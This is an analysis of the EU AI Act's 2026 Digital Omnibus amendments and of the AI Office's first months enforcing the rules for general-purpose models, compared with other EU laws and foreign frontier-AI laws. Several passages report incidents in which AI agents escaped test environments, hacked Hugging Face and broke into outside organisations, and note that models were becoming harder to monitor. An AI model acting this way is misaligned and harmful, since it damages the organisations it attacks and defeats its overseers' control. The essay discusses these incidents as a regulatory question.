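On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI. In EU jargon, an omnibus is one law that amends several others. It would delay the high-risk rules, which Regnier had ruled out four and a half months earlier. Virkkunen told reporters that it was "not about backing down from the rules", but about having standards and guidelines in place before they applied, according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*.

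The proposal set no fixed starting date for the rules. Borg Bugeja (2026) explained in *Digital Omnibus On AI Proposal* that the Commission would first have to confirm that companies had the standards and guidance they needed. The rules would begin six months later for sensitive uses such as hiring, and twelve months later for AI in regulated products. If the Commission had given this confirmation on 1 February 2027, the rules would have started on 1 August 2027 for hiring tools and on 1 February 2028 for medical devices. Without confirmation, they would have started in December 2027 and August 2028.

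The Parliament and the Council both rejected this mechanism, because companies would not have known their deadline until the Commission announced it. Instead, they wrote the two latest dates into the law. This gave companies certainty, but it also means that the longest delay the Commission's text would have allowed applies even if the standards arrive early.

In March 2026 both institutions also proposed to ban AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent, a ban the Commission had not asked for. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a guide by the law firm Cuatrecasas that traces each change to the institution that proposed it, shows that both institutions also undid some of the Commission's cuts. The Commission had wanted to end companies' duty to ensure that their staff understand AI, but the Parliament insisted on keeping a weaker version. Both institutions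 restored a stricter test for when a company may use sensitive personal data, such as data on health or ethnicity, to look for bias.

The negotiators expected to agree in late April but missed that date because they disagreed about Annex I, the list of product safety laws that the Act works alongside, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The high-risk rules apply directly to products in Section A, while products in Section B follow only their own safety laws, which are to include equivalent AI requirements later. The Parliament wanted to move all of Section A into Section B so that makers of toys, lifts and medical devices would have only one set of rules to follow, but in the end only machinery moved.

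The talks had little time because the high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. If the Omnibus had not been in force by then, companies would have had to meet rules whose standards did not yet exist. The negotiators reached a deal on 7 May (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal*). The Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*), and the Council approved it on 29 June (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The EU published the Omnibus as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline.

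### The old and new dates

Springlex's *Article 113 Entry into force and application* (2024), an online copy of the original article, gives most of the original dates, and the published text of the Omnibus gives the new ones.

| Rule | Original date | New date | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties for providers of general-purpose models, both tiers | 2 August 2025 | Same | Nothing in the duties |
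| The Commission's power to fine those providers | 2 August 2026 | Same | Nothing |
| Deadline for general-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | Same | Nothing |
| High-risk rules for sensitive uses such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months later |
| High-risk rules for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months later, and machinery follows its own safety law |
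| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market; same for newer ones | Four extra months for existing systems |
| Ban on AI that makes intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 | New |
| Duty to promote staff understanding of AI | 2 February 2025 | Same | Companies must support it but no longer have to ensure a sufficient level |
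| Deadline for each country to have a regulatory sandbox, where companies test AI under supervision | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 | 12 months later |

The European Union rewrote the parts of Article 113 that set the dates for the high-risk rules and the bans, but not the part on general-purpose models. The law firm Steptoe confirmed in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* that the amendments do not suspend or defer the duties for these models.

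Only one paragraph changed in the chapter on models. Under the original Article 56, the Commission could give a code of practice general validity across the EU by approving it through an implementing act, a binding decision on how to apply a law. The Commission has lost this way of giving a code more legal weight, and now only has to assess whether a code is adequate and publish the result. Companies can still rely on the code.

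Changes outside that chapter may matter more to the companies that make these models. From 2 December 2026, nobody may market an AI system whose purpose is to create intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers a general image generator if such images are a foreseeable and repeatable result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards against them. The maximum fine for breaking the ban is 7% of turnover, compared with 3% for breaching Article 55, which requires frontier developers to assess risks such as whether a model helps with cyberattacks.

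The Omnibus also makes it easier to fine companies that supply models for high-risk systems. The supplier must agree in writing with its customer on the information and technical access the customer needs in order to comply. Failing to do so will now count as a breach that authorities can fine once the high-risk rules begin. This helps close the gap the 2021 draft left between model makers and the companies that build on their models.

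### How the AI Office's powers grew

The original Act let the AI Office supervise AI systems that a provider built on its own general-purpose model. The Omnibus gave the office sole charge of most of these, including systems built by another company in the model provider's group. It also put the office in charge of AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise AI in several areas, including regulated products, critical infrastructure, policing, border control and the courts, as well as some systems that financial institutions provide.

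OpenAI, for example, makes both the GPT models and ChatGPT. The AI Office now supervises both, while national authorities still supervise hospitals and schools that use ChatGPT. If a national authority suspects that ChatGPT itself breaks the Act, it can ask the AI Office to investigate, and the office has four months to say whether it will.

The Omnibus describes in detail what the AI Office may do to the makers of the systems it supervises:

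- It can ask for information by a simple request, which a company may decline to answer, or by a formal decision, which a company may not.
- Its officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms.
- It can make a company's promises legally binding and close the case, then reopen it if the company breaks them.
- It can fine a company and add daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover until it complies. For a company with €20 billion in annual sales, that is about €2.7 million a day.

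Before the office decides that a company has broken the law, it must give the company its preliminary findings. It must also publish its decisions and name the company. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fines.

These powers apply to AI systems, not to the underlying models. The Act's chapter on supervising model providers, which the Omnibus did not change, lets the Commission demand documents and test a model, but does not expressly let officials enter a provider's offices. The AI Office can therefore search OpenAI's European premises when investigating ChatGPT, but probably not when investigating the GPT model itself. This limit may matter less than it seems, because the Omnibus allows the office to use what it finds for the purposes of the whole Act. Documents from an inspection of ChatGPT could plausibly support a case about the model, though a company would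 probably contest that in court.

The AI Office needs staff for the extra work. The Omnibus says the office "shall be allocated adequate resources", but also that this must not affect the normal budget procedure, so it guarantees no particular sum.

### Why the model rules kept their dates

In the recitals, the European Union's lawmakers blamed the delay to the high-risk rules on late standards and national authorities, and warned that starting on time could raise costs too much. Few people disputed the practical problem. According to The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity*, the IT lawyer Joerg Heidrich thought the original date was practically impossible to meet. The lawmakers did not explain why they left the model rules unchanged, so their reasons have to be inferred.

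The lawmakers' stated reasons for delay fit the model rules badly, which is probably the main reason they didn't delay those rules. Model providers have had a code of practice since 10 July 2025, a week after the executives complained that it was missing. They also don't depend on national authorities, since the AI Office supervises them directly. Formal European standards for general-purpose models don't exist either, which weakens this explanation. But the same recitals list codes of practice among the tools that help companies comply, so the lawmakers seem to have regarded a code as a good enough substitute. If the experts had finished the code months later, the executives would have had a much stronger case for pausing the model rules.

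The model duties were also harder to delay than rules that had not yet taken effect, because companies were already following them. Suspending them would have been unfair to providers that had already paid to comply. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the Omnibus weakened the duty to ensure that staff understand AI, which had applied since February 2025. The EU could also have postponed the Commission's power to fine model providers, which had not yet begun in November 2025, without changing the duties.

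Most of the pressure for a delay also came from companies with concerns other than the model rules. The high-risk rules apply to many manufacturers, banks and airlines, while the heaviest model duties apply to perhaps a dozen developers, most of them American. The April dispute over product safety laws fits this pattern, because European governments and MEPs were arguing about lifts and machinery. In 2023 France, Germany and Italy had fought over the model rules partly to protect Mistral and Aleph Alpha, but by August 2025 both companies had signed the code. A month earlier Mistral had also signed the executives' letter calling for a delay, but it was evidently prepared to manage without one.

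American pressure is a poor explanation for the outcome. TRT World cited media reports that Washington had raised concerns about the Act while American and European companies lobbied for easier rules. But if the Commission had written the Omnibus mainly to satisfy the Trump administration, the model rules would have been an obvious place to start, because they fall most heavily on American companies. The Commission may have left those rules alone partly to avoid appearing to give in, but there is no direct evidence for that. American lobbying may have had some influence on the delay to the high-risk rules, which also helps American companies that sell such systems in Europe.

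Several alarming incidents involving the newest models made news in 2026, too late to explain why the Commission left the model duties out of its proposal in November 2025. One of them, the hack of the model-sharing site Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, came in July 2026, after the Parliament and the Council had approved the final text. At most, growing worry in early 2026 may have discouraged MEPs and governments from adding the model rules to the negotiations.

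### How the forecasts did

Whether someone predicted the delay correctly depends almost entirely on which rules they meant.

| Who, in 2025 | What they expected or asked for | High-risk rules | Model rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virkkunen, June | Possible delay of "certain parts" if standards were late | Right | Consistent with no delay |
| Duball | Stopping the clock on the Act increasingly likely | Right | Wrong, if he meant the whole Act |
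| European chief executives, 3 July | A two-year pause for both | Got 12 to 16 months | Got nothing |
| Regnier for the Commission, 4 July | No pause | Wrong by November | Right |
| Civil-society groups, 9 July | A risk that simplification would weaken the Act | Partly right | Wrong so far |

The executives had made a request, not a forecast, but comparing it with the outcome shows how much industry got. On the high-risk rules, industry got fairly close to what they asked for. Their letter had little visible effect on the rules for models, partly because the missing document they had complained about appeared a week later.

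Virkkunen did best because she named both the condition and the limited scope. She also had a large say in the outcome, so this is weak evidence of forecasting skill. Regnier's statement was wrong about the high-risk rules. A company that relied on it in July 2025 and spent heavily to be ready by August 2026 had reason to feel misled.

The civil-society groups described the Commission's proposal better than they described the final law. When the Commission reopened the text, it did propose cuts, such as ending the staff training duty. The Brussels Times reported that the deal restored another requirement, that providers register systems they consider exempt from the high-risk category. The final law still weakens the training duty and simplifies paperwork for more companies, which the groups would count as losses. But it also adds a new ban, strengthens the AI Office and keeps the original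 model duties, so it is hard to call it a general rollback.

CCIA Europe's warning that innovation might stall without a pause held up poorly for general-purpose models. The rules for those models began on time, and developers kept releasing models in Europe and elsewhere. The warning remains untested for high-risk systems, because the rules for them were delayed, as CCIA Europe had wanted.

Michael McNamara, an Irish MEP, told an IAPP event in 2025 that a delay was acceptable, but that a long one would deprive the Act of "the momentum it needs to work". Nobody can check this prediction yet. He would be right only if the high-risk rules start in December 2027 and then go unenforced, or are delayed again.

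The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo thought the delay had solved very little. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) called the changes "more cosmetic than real", because the Act still demanded too much of high-risk systems and the EU had only gained time. She and EDRi wanted opposite things from the Omnibus, and neither got them. If she is right about the high-risk duties, companies will ask for another pause in 2027. In November 2026 the Commission was still preparing for the new date. It had drafted a form that some users of high-risk systems would use from 2 December 2027 to assess the effects on people's rights.

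### Whether anyone has tried to reopen the model rules since

As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that the Commission has proposed postponing or rewriting the duties for general-purpose models. The formal proposal would have to come from the Commission, since neither the Parliament nor the Council can propose a law of this kind. A lobby group or a single government may well have suggested such a change, which would be much easier to miss.

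Public pressure in autumn 2026 was mostly for stricter enforcement. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that Virkkunen had told a conference the EU would keep enforcing its rules despite American resistance. The same issue covered criticism in Europe that enforcement was slow and short of resources. In November, Uuk reported on an open letter to EU leaders from three AI policy organisations, with two MEPs and the AI researcher Stuart Russell among its supporters. The organisations wanted the EU to use all of its powers over model providers, from testing models to fines and removal from the market, and to check what companies declare about their own models, including how much compute they used.

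The Commission could still lighten the model rules without reopening the Act. It could raise the 10^25 threshold by delegated act, and the Parliament and the Council would have three months to object, or six if either asked for more time. The EU's review of the Act's copyright provisions could also lead to a proposal to change one of the providers' duties, though the change might make it stricter.

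## From August 2026: whether the AI Office enforces the rules

The Omnibus left the duties for general-purpose models in place, and on 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce them through the AI Office. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute had feared that an Act with only voluntary codes would become a "paper tiger". By 2026 the duties were binding, but many critics still doubted that the AI Office could or would make companies meet them.

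### Why critics expected weak enforcement

Staffing was the most common complaint. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, called the AI Office "significantly underresourced relative to its mandate". He thought the Omnibus would make this worse by giving the office more to supervise, and that even fewer people outside it were qualified to test frontier models. He cited a report by the policy organisation Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reported that in July 2026 Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, said only about 35 people worked on enforcement.

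A shortage like this is hard to fix because the AI Office can't outbid frontier developers for people who know how to test frontier models. EU staff rules set the salary grades for all EU institutions. Critics seldom estimate how much harm these pay limits do, so this complaint is harder to check than the one about headcount.

The office also had no right to see the models before August 2026. After revelations about Anthropic's Mythos model, Piotr Müller, a Polish MEP, asked the Commission whether it had the technical capacity to enforce rules for advanced models. According to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, Virkkunen replied that most of the office's safety staff had technical backgrounds and that access to models would become mandatory in August "where necessary". Until then, the EU depended on companies to offer access voluntarily. Anthropic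 had offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos.

Others doubted that the Commission would dare to enforce the rules. In July 2026 it announced an €890 million fine against Google under the Digital Markets Act, which regulates how the largest online platforms compete. President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". Most frontier developers are American, so any serious penalty under the AI Act risked the same reaction.

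Critics gained another argument from the twelve months starting in August 2025, when the duties applied without sanctions. Figueiredo reported in 2025 that the Commission was relying on alerts from a panel of independent scientists to investigate possible violations during those twelve months. But the Commission did not announce the panel's members until 1 June 2026, so nobody could send an alert for the first ten months.

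These critics gave no probabilities, and most were describing a danger rather than predicting an outcome. Touzet came closest to a testable forecast when she told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement were "likely to set the tone for years". Six months ends on 2 February 2027. Her organisation had joined others in urging von der Leyen and Virkkunen to use the new powers "with confidence and resolve", and she wanted that advice on record before the first decisions.

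### The Commission's preference for dialogue

The Commission did not promise many penalties. Its online guide for companies called technical compliance dialogues, in which staff talk with a company about its safety work, a "first tool of choice". The Commission added that "in one important way, nothing changes in August". An official told Soares that the AI Office wanted a "constructive dialogue" with providers.

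There are good reasons for this. Companies know far more about their models than any regulator does, and they may explain more in a conversation than in a letter drafted by lawyers. Article 55 is also so vague that a provider may not know what the office will accept. A small office can cover a lot by concentrating on a few companies, and Touzet herself wanted it to focus on the handful that build the most capable models.

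The disadvantage of informal dialogue is that outsiders cannot tell whether it is useful. A company also risks less in an informal conversation, because the Act's specific penalty for misleading answers applies to formal requests. Dialogue works best if companies believe that a poor answer will lead to a formal request.

Christoph thought the office could show early that it would enforce the rules by sending requests soon after 2 August, treating companies that had signed the code differently from those that had not, and turning early talks into binding commitments. He contrasted this with an office that waited for something to go wrong. He also saw an advantage over the GDPR, because one central authority imposes the fines rather than 27 sets of national authorities.

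### The steps from a request to a fine

The Commission usually starts with a request for information. According to Mondaq, the request must give its legal basis and purpose, list the information required, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect or incomplete answers. Companies that build products on a model also have a right to complain to the AI Office about the model's provider, which can trigger a request.

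If the answers are not enough, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. An alert from the scientific panel can also lead to an evaluation. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted thirteen days before the powers began, sets the rules for this step. The Commission can ask for a model's source code, its weights and access to the servers it runs on, up to everything the company's own employees can use. It can also make the company switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators did. Otherwise, a company could learn which tests the Commission runs and prepare its next model for them.

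The regulation largely resolves the complaint about access, at least in law, but it can't supply people who know how to work with a frontier model's weights. The Commission must check whether an outside expert has had contracts with the provider during the previous year or longer. This could rule out many of the best-qualified evaluators, since frontier developers are their main customers.

Under Article 93, the Commission can also order a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before doing so, it can hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company offers commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition cases, where companies often change their behaviour in return for an end to the investigation.

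The Commission doesn't have to take these steps in order. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, it can order interim measures based on an apparent breach, before it opens proceedings. These can include keeping a model off the market.

Before the Commission can fine a company, it has to open proceedings, send preliminary findings and give the company at least 21 days to respond. The response can't exceed 50 pages, not counting annexes. The company can see the documents behind the findings, but some of them only through outside lawyers and experts. The Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine. Each formal step, including a request for information, restarts the five years, but the total can't normally exceed ten.

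The maximum fine for ignoring a request is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Mondaq reports. Article 101 sets this limit for all breaches by model providers, including a failure to answer. Christoph instead gives 1% or €7.5 million, which is the Article 99 limit for giving misleading information to national authorities and to the bodies that certify high-risk systems.

### How many people the office has

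Virkkunen told Müller that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, with over 40 in its safety unit. At the end of July a Commission official told Soares that it had 145 staff in six teams, with 38 working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 in the evaluation unit. The team figures are close enough to suggest that each of them, and probably Touzet's 35, describes one of two teams of similar size.

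The Commission also proposed 38 more employees for the new enforcement work, in addition to the 38 people already in the safety team. Fortune (2026) reported on 31 July that the office was "now expanding" by that number, but Soares wrote that the new posts still depended on the EU's 2027 budget, so they were only planned when enforcement began.

The safety and compliance teams together had 72 people. If all the new staff joined them, they would have 110, which is 50 fewer than Pour Demain recommended for 2030. The Omnibus did not guarantee funding for any more staff.

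Whether 72 people are too few depends on the task. The models on Epoch's list of those above the 10^25 threshold came from 12 developers, so the safety team had about three people for each. Three people can read a company's safety documents closely and ask good questions, but they probably can't independently test several new flagship models a year, since a single thorough evaluation of cyberattack or biological weapons risks takes a specialised team.

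A scientific panel of outside experts is supposed to fill some of the gap. It has 60 members with two-year terms, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh is its chair and Nicolas Moës is its vice-chair. A simple majority of members can send the Commission an alert about a model, and one-third can authorise a request for information, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. There is no public sign that the panel has sent an alert.

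The office also opened channels for complaints and for whistleblowers, as the chairs of the code's safety chapter had asked. The office could learn more from an employee's tip than from a long questionnaire, but the public can't see how many tips it receives.

### What the office did from August to December

The AI Office used its formal powers sooner than many critics had feared, but by early December it had used only the mildest ones.

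| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 2 August | Powers over model providers begin |
| 24 August | First formal requests for information |
| 1 September | The Commission confirms that it has sent requests to more than 30 companies |
| 9 October | Special meeting of the scientific panel on loss of control of models |
| 14 October | Euronews reports requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' break-ins |
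| 6 November | Further questions to both companies |
| December | Bloomberg reports plans for formal proceedings; the Commission says it has only sent requests |

The first information requests are much more likely to have gone out on 24 August than on 29 August. Mätzler, whose firm acts as EU representative for model providers, gives the earlier date, while Mondaq gives the later one, which was a Saturday. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had already received requests.

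According to Mondaq, the AI Office sent two sets of requests. It asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor models after release. It also asked more than 30 companies for their training summaries and for details of how they complied with copyright law. Those companies had neither published a summary nor taken part in informal dialogue with the office. AIAL, the Dublin research lab, had estimated two weeks earlier that 20 models lacked a summary, so the office seems to have searched more widely than the lab.

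Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports Virkkunen's explanation that the safety requests had not gone to every provider because the Commission had already held close talks with some of them. This partly matches Christoph's advice. The office began quickly and treated companies differently, but based on whether they had talked to it rather than whether they had signed the code. This gives companies that have ignored the office a fairly strong incentive to start talking. It also lets a company avoid a formal request by cooperating in private, where outsiders can't judge its answers.

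The requests came after several incidents that summer. In July, agents running on two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and on 31 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests. Virkkunen later mentioned incidents involving Google DeepMind, Meta and independent evaluators too, according to Punto Informatico's Italian news report *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

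OpenAI and Anthropic first gave the AI Office documents about the incidents voluntarily. The office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, Constantin (2026) wrote in October in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews. If the Commission's preference for dialogue is serious, it should work this way, with formal demands when the answers fall short.

On 6 November the office sent both companies more questions. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the Commission had received incident reports but still lacked an overall picture, and wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. She said the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, and that companies did not always know what their own agents were doing, as reported in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The questions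 also covered changes to the companies' safety practices, and reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk.

Virkkunen's account partly supports the critics. Incident reporting is one of the four duties for the most capable models, and more than a year after that duty began, the regulator still couldn't say how many serious incidents there had been. But she said both companies had reported incidents, so the duty was producing some information.

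She may also have overstated the law when she told the journalists that the Act obliges providers of very capable models to have outside experts test them. That duty comes from the code, not from Article 55. The distinction may matter little to OpenAI and Anthropic, which signed the code. A company such as Meta, which did not sign, could object if the Commission treated the lack of outside testers as a breach in itself.

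In October the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against the two companies, though several headlines said the EU was "investigating" them, which is fair in the ordinary sense. In December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited people familiar with the matter who expected proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

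As of early December, there is no public record of a formal evaluation of a model, an order to change or withdraw one, a finding that a provider broke the rules, or a fine. Of these, an evaluation is the most likely to have happened without becoming public, because the Commission could have asked for access to a model without announcing it.

### Whether companies could ignore the requests

The August requests were titled "Simple request for information". Companies can decline to answer a simple request under EU competition law and under the Omnibus's rules for AI systems, so a lawyer could reasonably have concluded that answering these was voluntary.

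The requests for information were almost certainly binding. Article 91, which governs requests to model providers, requires them to supply the information and has no separate provision for voluntary requests. Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply. Mondaq also describes the requests as legally binding, and Virkkunen had told Müller that requests would become mandatory in August.

The title still matters a little, because the Commission has not published the letters. If they told companies that answering was optional, it would be hard to fine a company for not answering. Nobody has yet had to argue the point in public. Virkkunen said in November that the large companies had answered the August questions, but it is unclear whether all of the other 30 or so did.

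### Whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test

The companies have a better argument on whether the Act applies to what happened in their tests. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented the cases as a test of whether the rules cover a model that escapes before release.

The Act covers providers that place a general-purpose model on the EU market, but it excludes research, testing and development before that point. Some lawyers conclude that the Act does not cover an unreleased model, whatever it does during a test. The exclusion doesn't apply to testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines this as deliberately trying out a system outside a laboratory to collect data, so an accidental escape doesn't fit the definition well.

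A Commission official interpreted the rules differently, according to Punto Informatico. The official said the Commission would not apply them during testing, but they would apply once a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as had happened with Hugging Face. This probably explains why the November questions covered where the EU had been affected.

The Act's wording seems to me to give the official's reading little support. Under the Act, placing a model on the market means supplying it for the first time, in the course of business, for others to distribute or use. A model that breaks into a company's servers affects that company, but nobody has supplied the company with anything. If a court accepted that any effect in Europe was enough, the requirement that a model be placed on the market would mean very little.

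The Commission has better arguments, and they are strongest for a model already on sale in the EU. The exclusion covers only testing before release, so a provider that tests a released model again must still assess the model's risks and protect it. Stan described one of the two OpenAI models in the Hugging Face attack as the company's flagship. If that model was available in Europe in July, the dispute over unreleased models may not decide the OpenAI case.

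An unreleased model that the company plans to sell in Europe is a harder case. The duty to notify the Commission can begin before training ends, and Article 55 covers risks that come from a model's development, so lawmakers evidently expected some duties to begin before release. Signatories of the code also promised to manage risks over a model's whole life. But a code can't extend the law, and a company could argue that the Act would have said so if lawmakers had meant duties other than notification to begin early. Once the model goes on sale, the company has to account for known risks, so it could not leave the escape out of its assessment.

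The Commission has the weakest case against a model that a company builds only for its own use and never sells. Such a model could be more dangerous than anything on the market and still fall outside the Act. The people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested treating the incidents as a failure of risk assessment instead. The Commission would then ask whether the company's system for controlling its models was adequate, and the model's escape would be evidence about that system. The Commission would still have to show that the risk assessment was deficient for at least one model on the EU market, where OpenAI and Anthropic both sell several models.

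Timing may also make fines harder to impose. The Hugging Face attack and the incidents that Anthropic disclosed on 31 July happened before 2 August 2026, when the power to fine began. The duties already applied, but EU law generally forbids penalties for conduct that was not punishable at the time, so the companies could argue that they can't be fined for these incidents. The Commission could avoid much of this dispute by showing that the same weaknesses continued into August, or by building its case on how a company reported and corrected them afterwards.

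The office can still ask questions, since it may need the answers to learn which models were involved and whether they were on the market. The dispute will matter if the Commission tries to impose a penalty, and the EU courts would then probably decide it.

### How long other EU laws took

Four months without a fine is normal for EU digital law.

| Law | Duties or powers began | First formal proceedings against a large technology company | First fine against one | Time to that fine |
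|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | 25 May 2018 | Varied by country | Google, €50 million, by the French authority, 21 January 2019 | 8 months |
| Digital Services Act, largest platforms | 25 August 2023 | X, 18 December 2023 | X, €120 million, 5 December 2025 | 27 months |
| Digital Markets Act | 7 March 2024 | Apple, Alphabet and Meta, 25 March 2024 | Apple, €500 million, and Meta, €200 million, 23 April 2025 | 13 months |
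| AI Act, rules for models | 2 August 2026 (powers) | None by early December 2026 | None | |

National authorities fined smaller organisations, including a Portuguese hospital, within months of the GDPR starting to apply. The authorities had decades of experience with earlier data protection laws, and campaigners had complaints against Google ready in the first week.

At the pace of these three laws, the first AI Act fine against a large developer would come around the end of March 2027, in September 2027 or in November 2028, depending on the law. The Digital Services Act is the closest comparison, because the Commission enforces it and it requires companies to assess broad risks to society. Christoph also used it as his precedent, noting that its early proceedings brought no fines in the first year but still persuaded platforms to take the law more seriously.

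The AI Office sent its first requests 22 days after its powers began, while the Commission took 48 days to send X its first request under the Digital Services Act. The Commission opened proceedings against X after 115 days, and the AI Office reached that point on 25 November 2026 without opening any. Opening proceedings in December or January would put it only slightly behind the Commission's pace with X.

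The comparison makes the AI Office look better than it should in one respect, because the rules had already applied to model providers for a year when enforcement began, and the office had spent that year talking to them. Counting from August 2025, the Commission has had 16 months to learn where companies fall short. But the Digital Services Act team was larger and could draw on years of competition cases, while nobody had enforced rules on frontier models before.

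### What would settle the forecast

The record so far fits both a weak regulator and an ordinary one, because neither would normally have fined a frontier developer by December. It already counts against the most pessimistic prediction, that the office would ask for nothing or that American pressure would stop it from questioning American companies. The Commission sent requests to American companies within weeks of Trump's threat. But a request carries little political risk, and it is easier to defend when, as Virkkunen pointed out, several US states are also investigating.

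Formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic by 2 February 2027 would fall within Touzet's six months and would show that the Commission was willing to risk a dispute with Washington. They would be weaker evidence that the office could finish a case, since the case against X took almost two years from its opening to a fine. A missed date in January would also be weak evidence, because Bloomberg's sources had already allowed for delay.

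The critics' central claim is that the AI Office lacks the people and access to check what companies tell it. Evaluating a model would test that claim better than requesting information, which only gets the office more statements from companies. If the office obtained access to a frontier model under Article 92, ran its own tests and acted on the results, the claim would be wrong even if no fine followed. Binding commitments that changed how a company contains its agents would also count against the forecast, if the Commission published enough of them for outsiders to check.

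A fine would not necessarily show that the Commission enforces the duties for the most capable models, because it could be for a small developer's failure to publish a training summary, which is the easiest breach to prove. A case against a Chinese developer that has not signed the code and has few assets in Europe would be a harder test of the Commission's reach, since the Commission might have to restrict the model's sale to have any effect.

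The forecast of weak enforcement would be largely right if, by August 2028, two years after its powers began, the Commission had not evaluated any frontier model, made any company's commitments binding or found any frontier developer in breach. At the same stage, the slowest of the three comparisons was within a few months of its first fine. The critics did not predict another possible outcome, in which the Commission acts against OpenAI or Anthropic but the EU's courts rule that the Act does not cover models in testing. In that case, the office would have been willing to enforce the rules, but the law that Parliament and the governments wrote would have a gap.

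## 2024 to 2026: what other governments and companies took from the EU rules

When the Commission gained the power to fine model providers in August 2026, South Korea and California already had laws in force for the most capable models, and New York's governor had signed one. The EU had adopted its rules first. This timing fits the forecasts of a Brussels effect but is weak evidence for them, because a foreign law counts only if the EU helped cause it. For frontier models, the available records more often show an American source.

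### Nine governments compared

The table covers only rules for the most capable models, so it leaves out areas such as hiring tools, where the EU may have had more influence. Each status listed is the latest on record, and Brazil's is older than the others.

| Place | Status | Rule for the most capable models | Signs of borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | In force since 22 January 2026; no fines for at least a year | Assess and reduce risks, respond to accidents, report to the ministry; 10^26 FLOP plus two other tests | Ministry cited the US figure and noted the EU's |
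| California, SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents, protect whistleblowers; 10^26 FLOP, with the fullest duties above $500 million in revenue | Figure from the US order of 2023 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Signed December 2025; starts 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours; same threshold as California | Follows California |
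| Illinois, SB 315 | Approved by June 2026 | Similar to California's, plus compulsory outside evaluation | Follows other state bills; the EU code also has outside evaluation |
| Japan, AI promotion law | In force since 2025 | None, and no penalties | None on this point |
| Brazil, bill 2338 | Passed by the Senate in December 2024; before the lower house in 2025 | Extra duties for general-purpose systems with "systemic risk"; no fixed compute figure | Uses the EU's term |
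| Vietnam, AI law | In force since March 2026 | Sorts AI systems by risk; no compute threshold known | Categories resemble the EU's |
| United Kingdom | No general AI law | Voluntary testing by a government institute | None |
| United States, federal | Voluntary scheme since June 2026; draft bill in Congress | Companies may give the government access before release | Draft builds on state laws |

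None of the nine is known to have adopted the EU's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares six American state bills with the EU code and two voluntary frameworks, finds broad agreement that developers should publish a safety framework, look for dangerous capabilities and reduce the risks they find. The texts differ on which models and harms the rules should cover.

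In May 2026, CSIS counted three models above 10^26 in Epoch's estimates and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. The EU's upper tier would cover all of them, while California's law, with a threshold ten times higher, would cover three. These counts are rough, but California's law clearly leaves out many models that have to meet the EU's heaviest duties.

### South Korea: European categories and an American threshold

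South Korea's parliament merged 19 bills into the AI Basic Act and passed it on 26 December 2024. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes it as following the EU Act and a Colorado law, while *Korea's New AI Law*, from the Brussels think tank ECIPE, argues that it did not come from the EU. They can both be right, because different parts of the Korean Act have different origins.

The rules on sensitive uses, such as hiring and medical devices, resemble the EU's. Lawmakers called these uses "high-risk AI" until November 2024, when they merged the bills and switched to "high-impact AI". Large foreign companies must also appoint a local representative, much as the EU requires.

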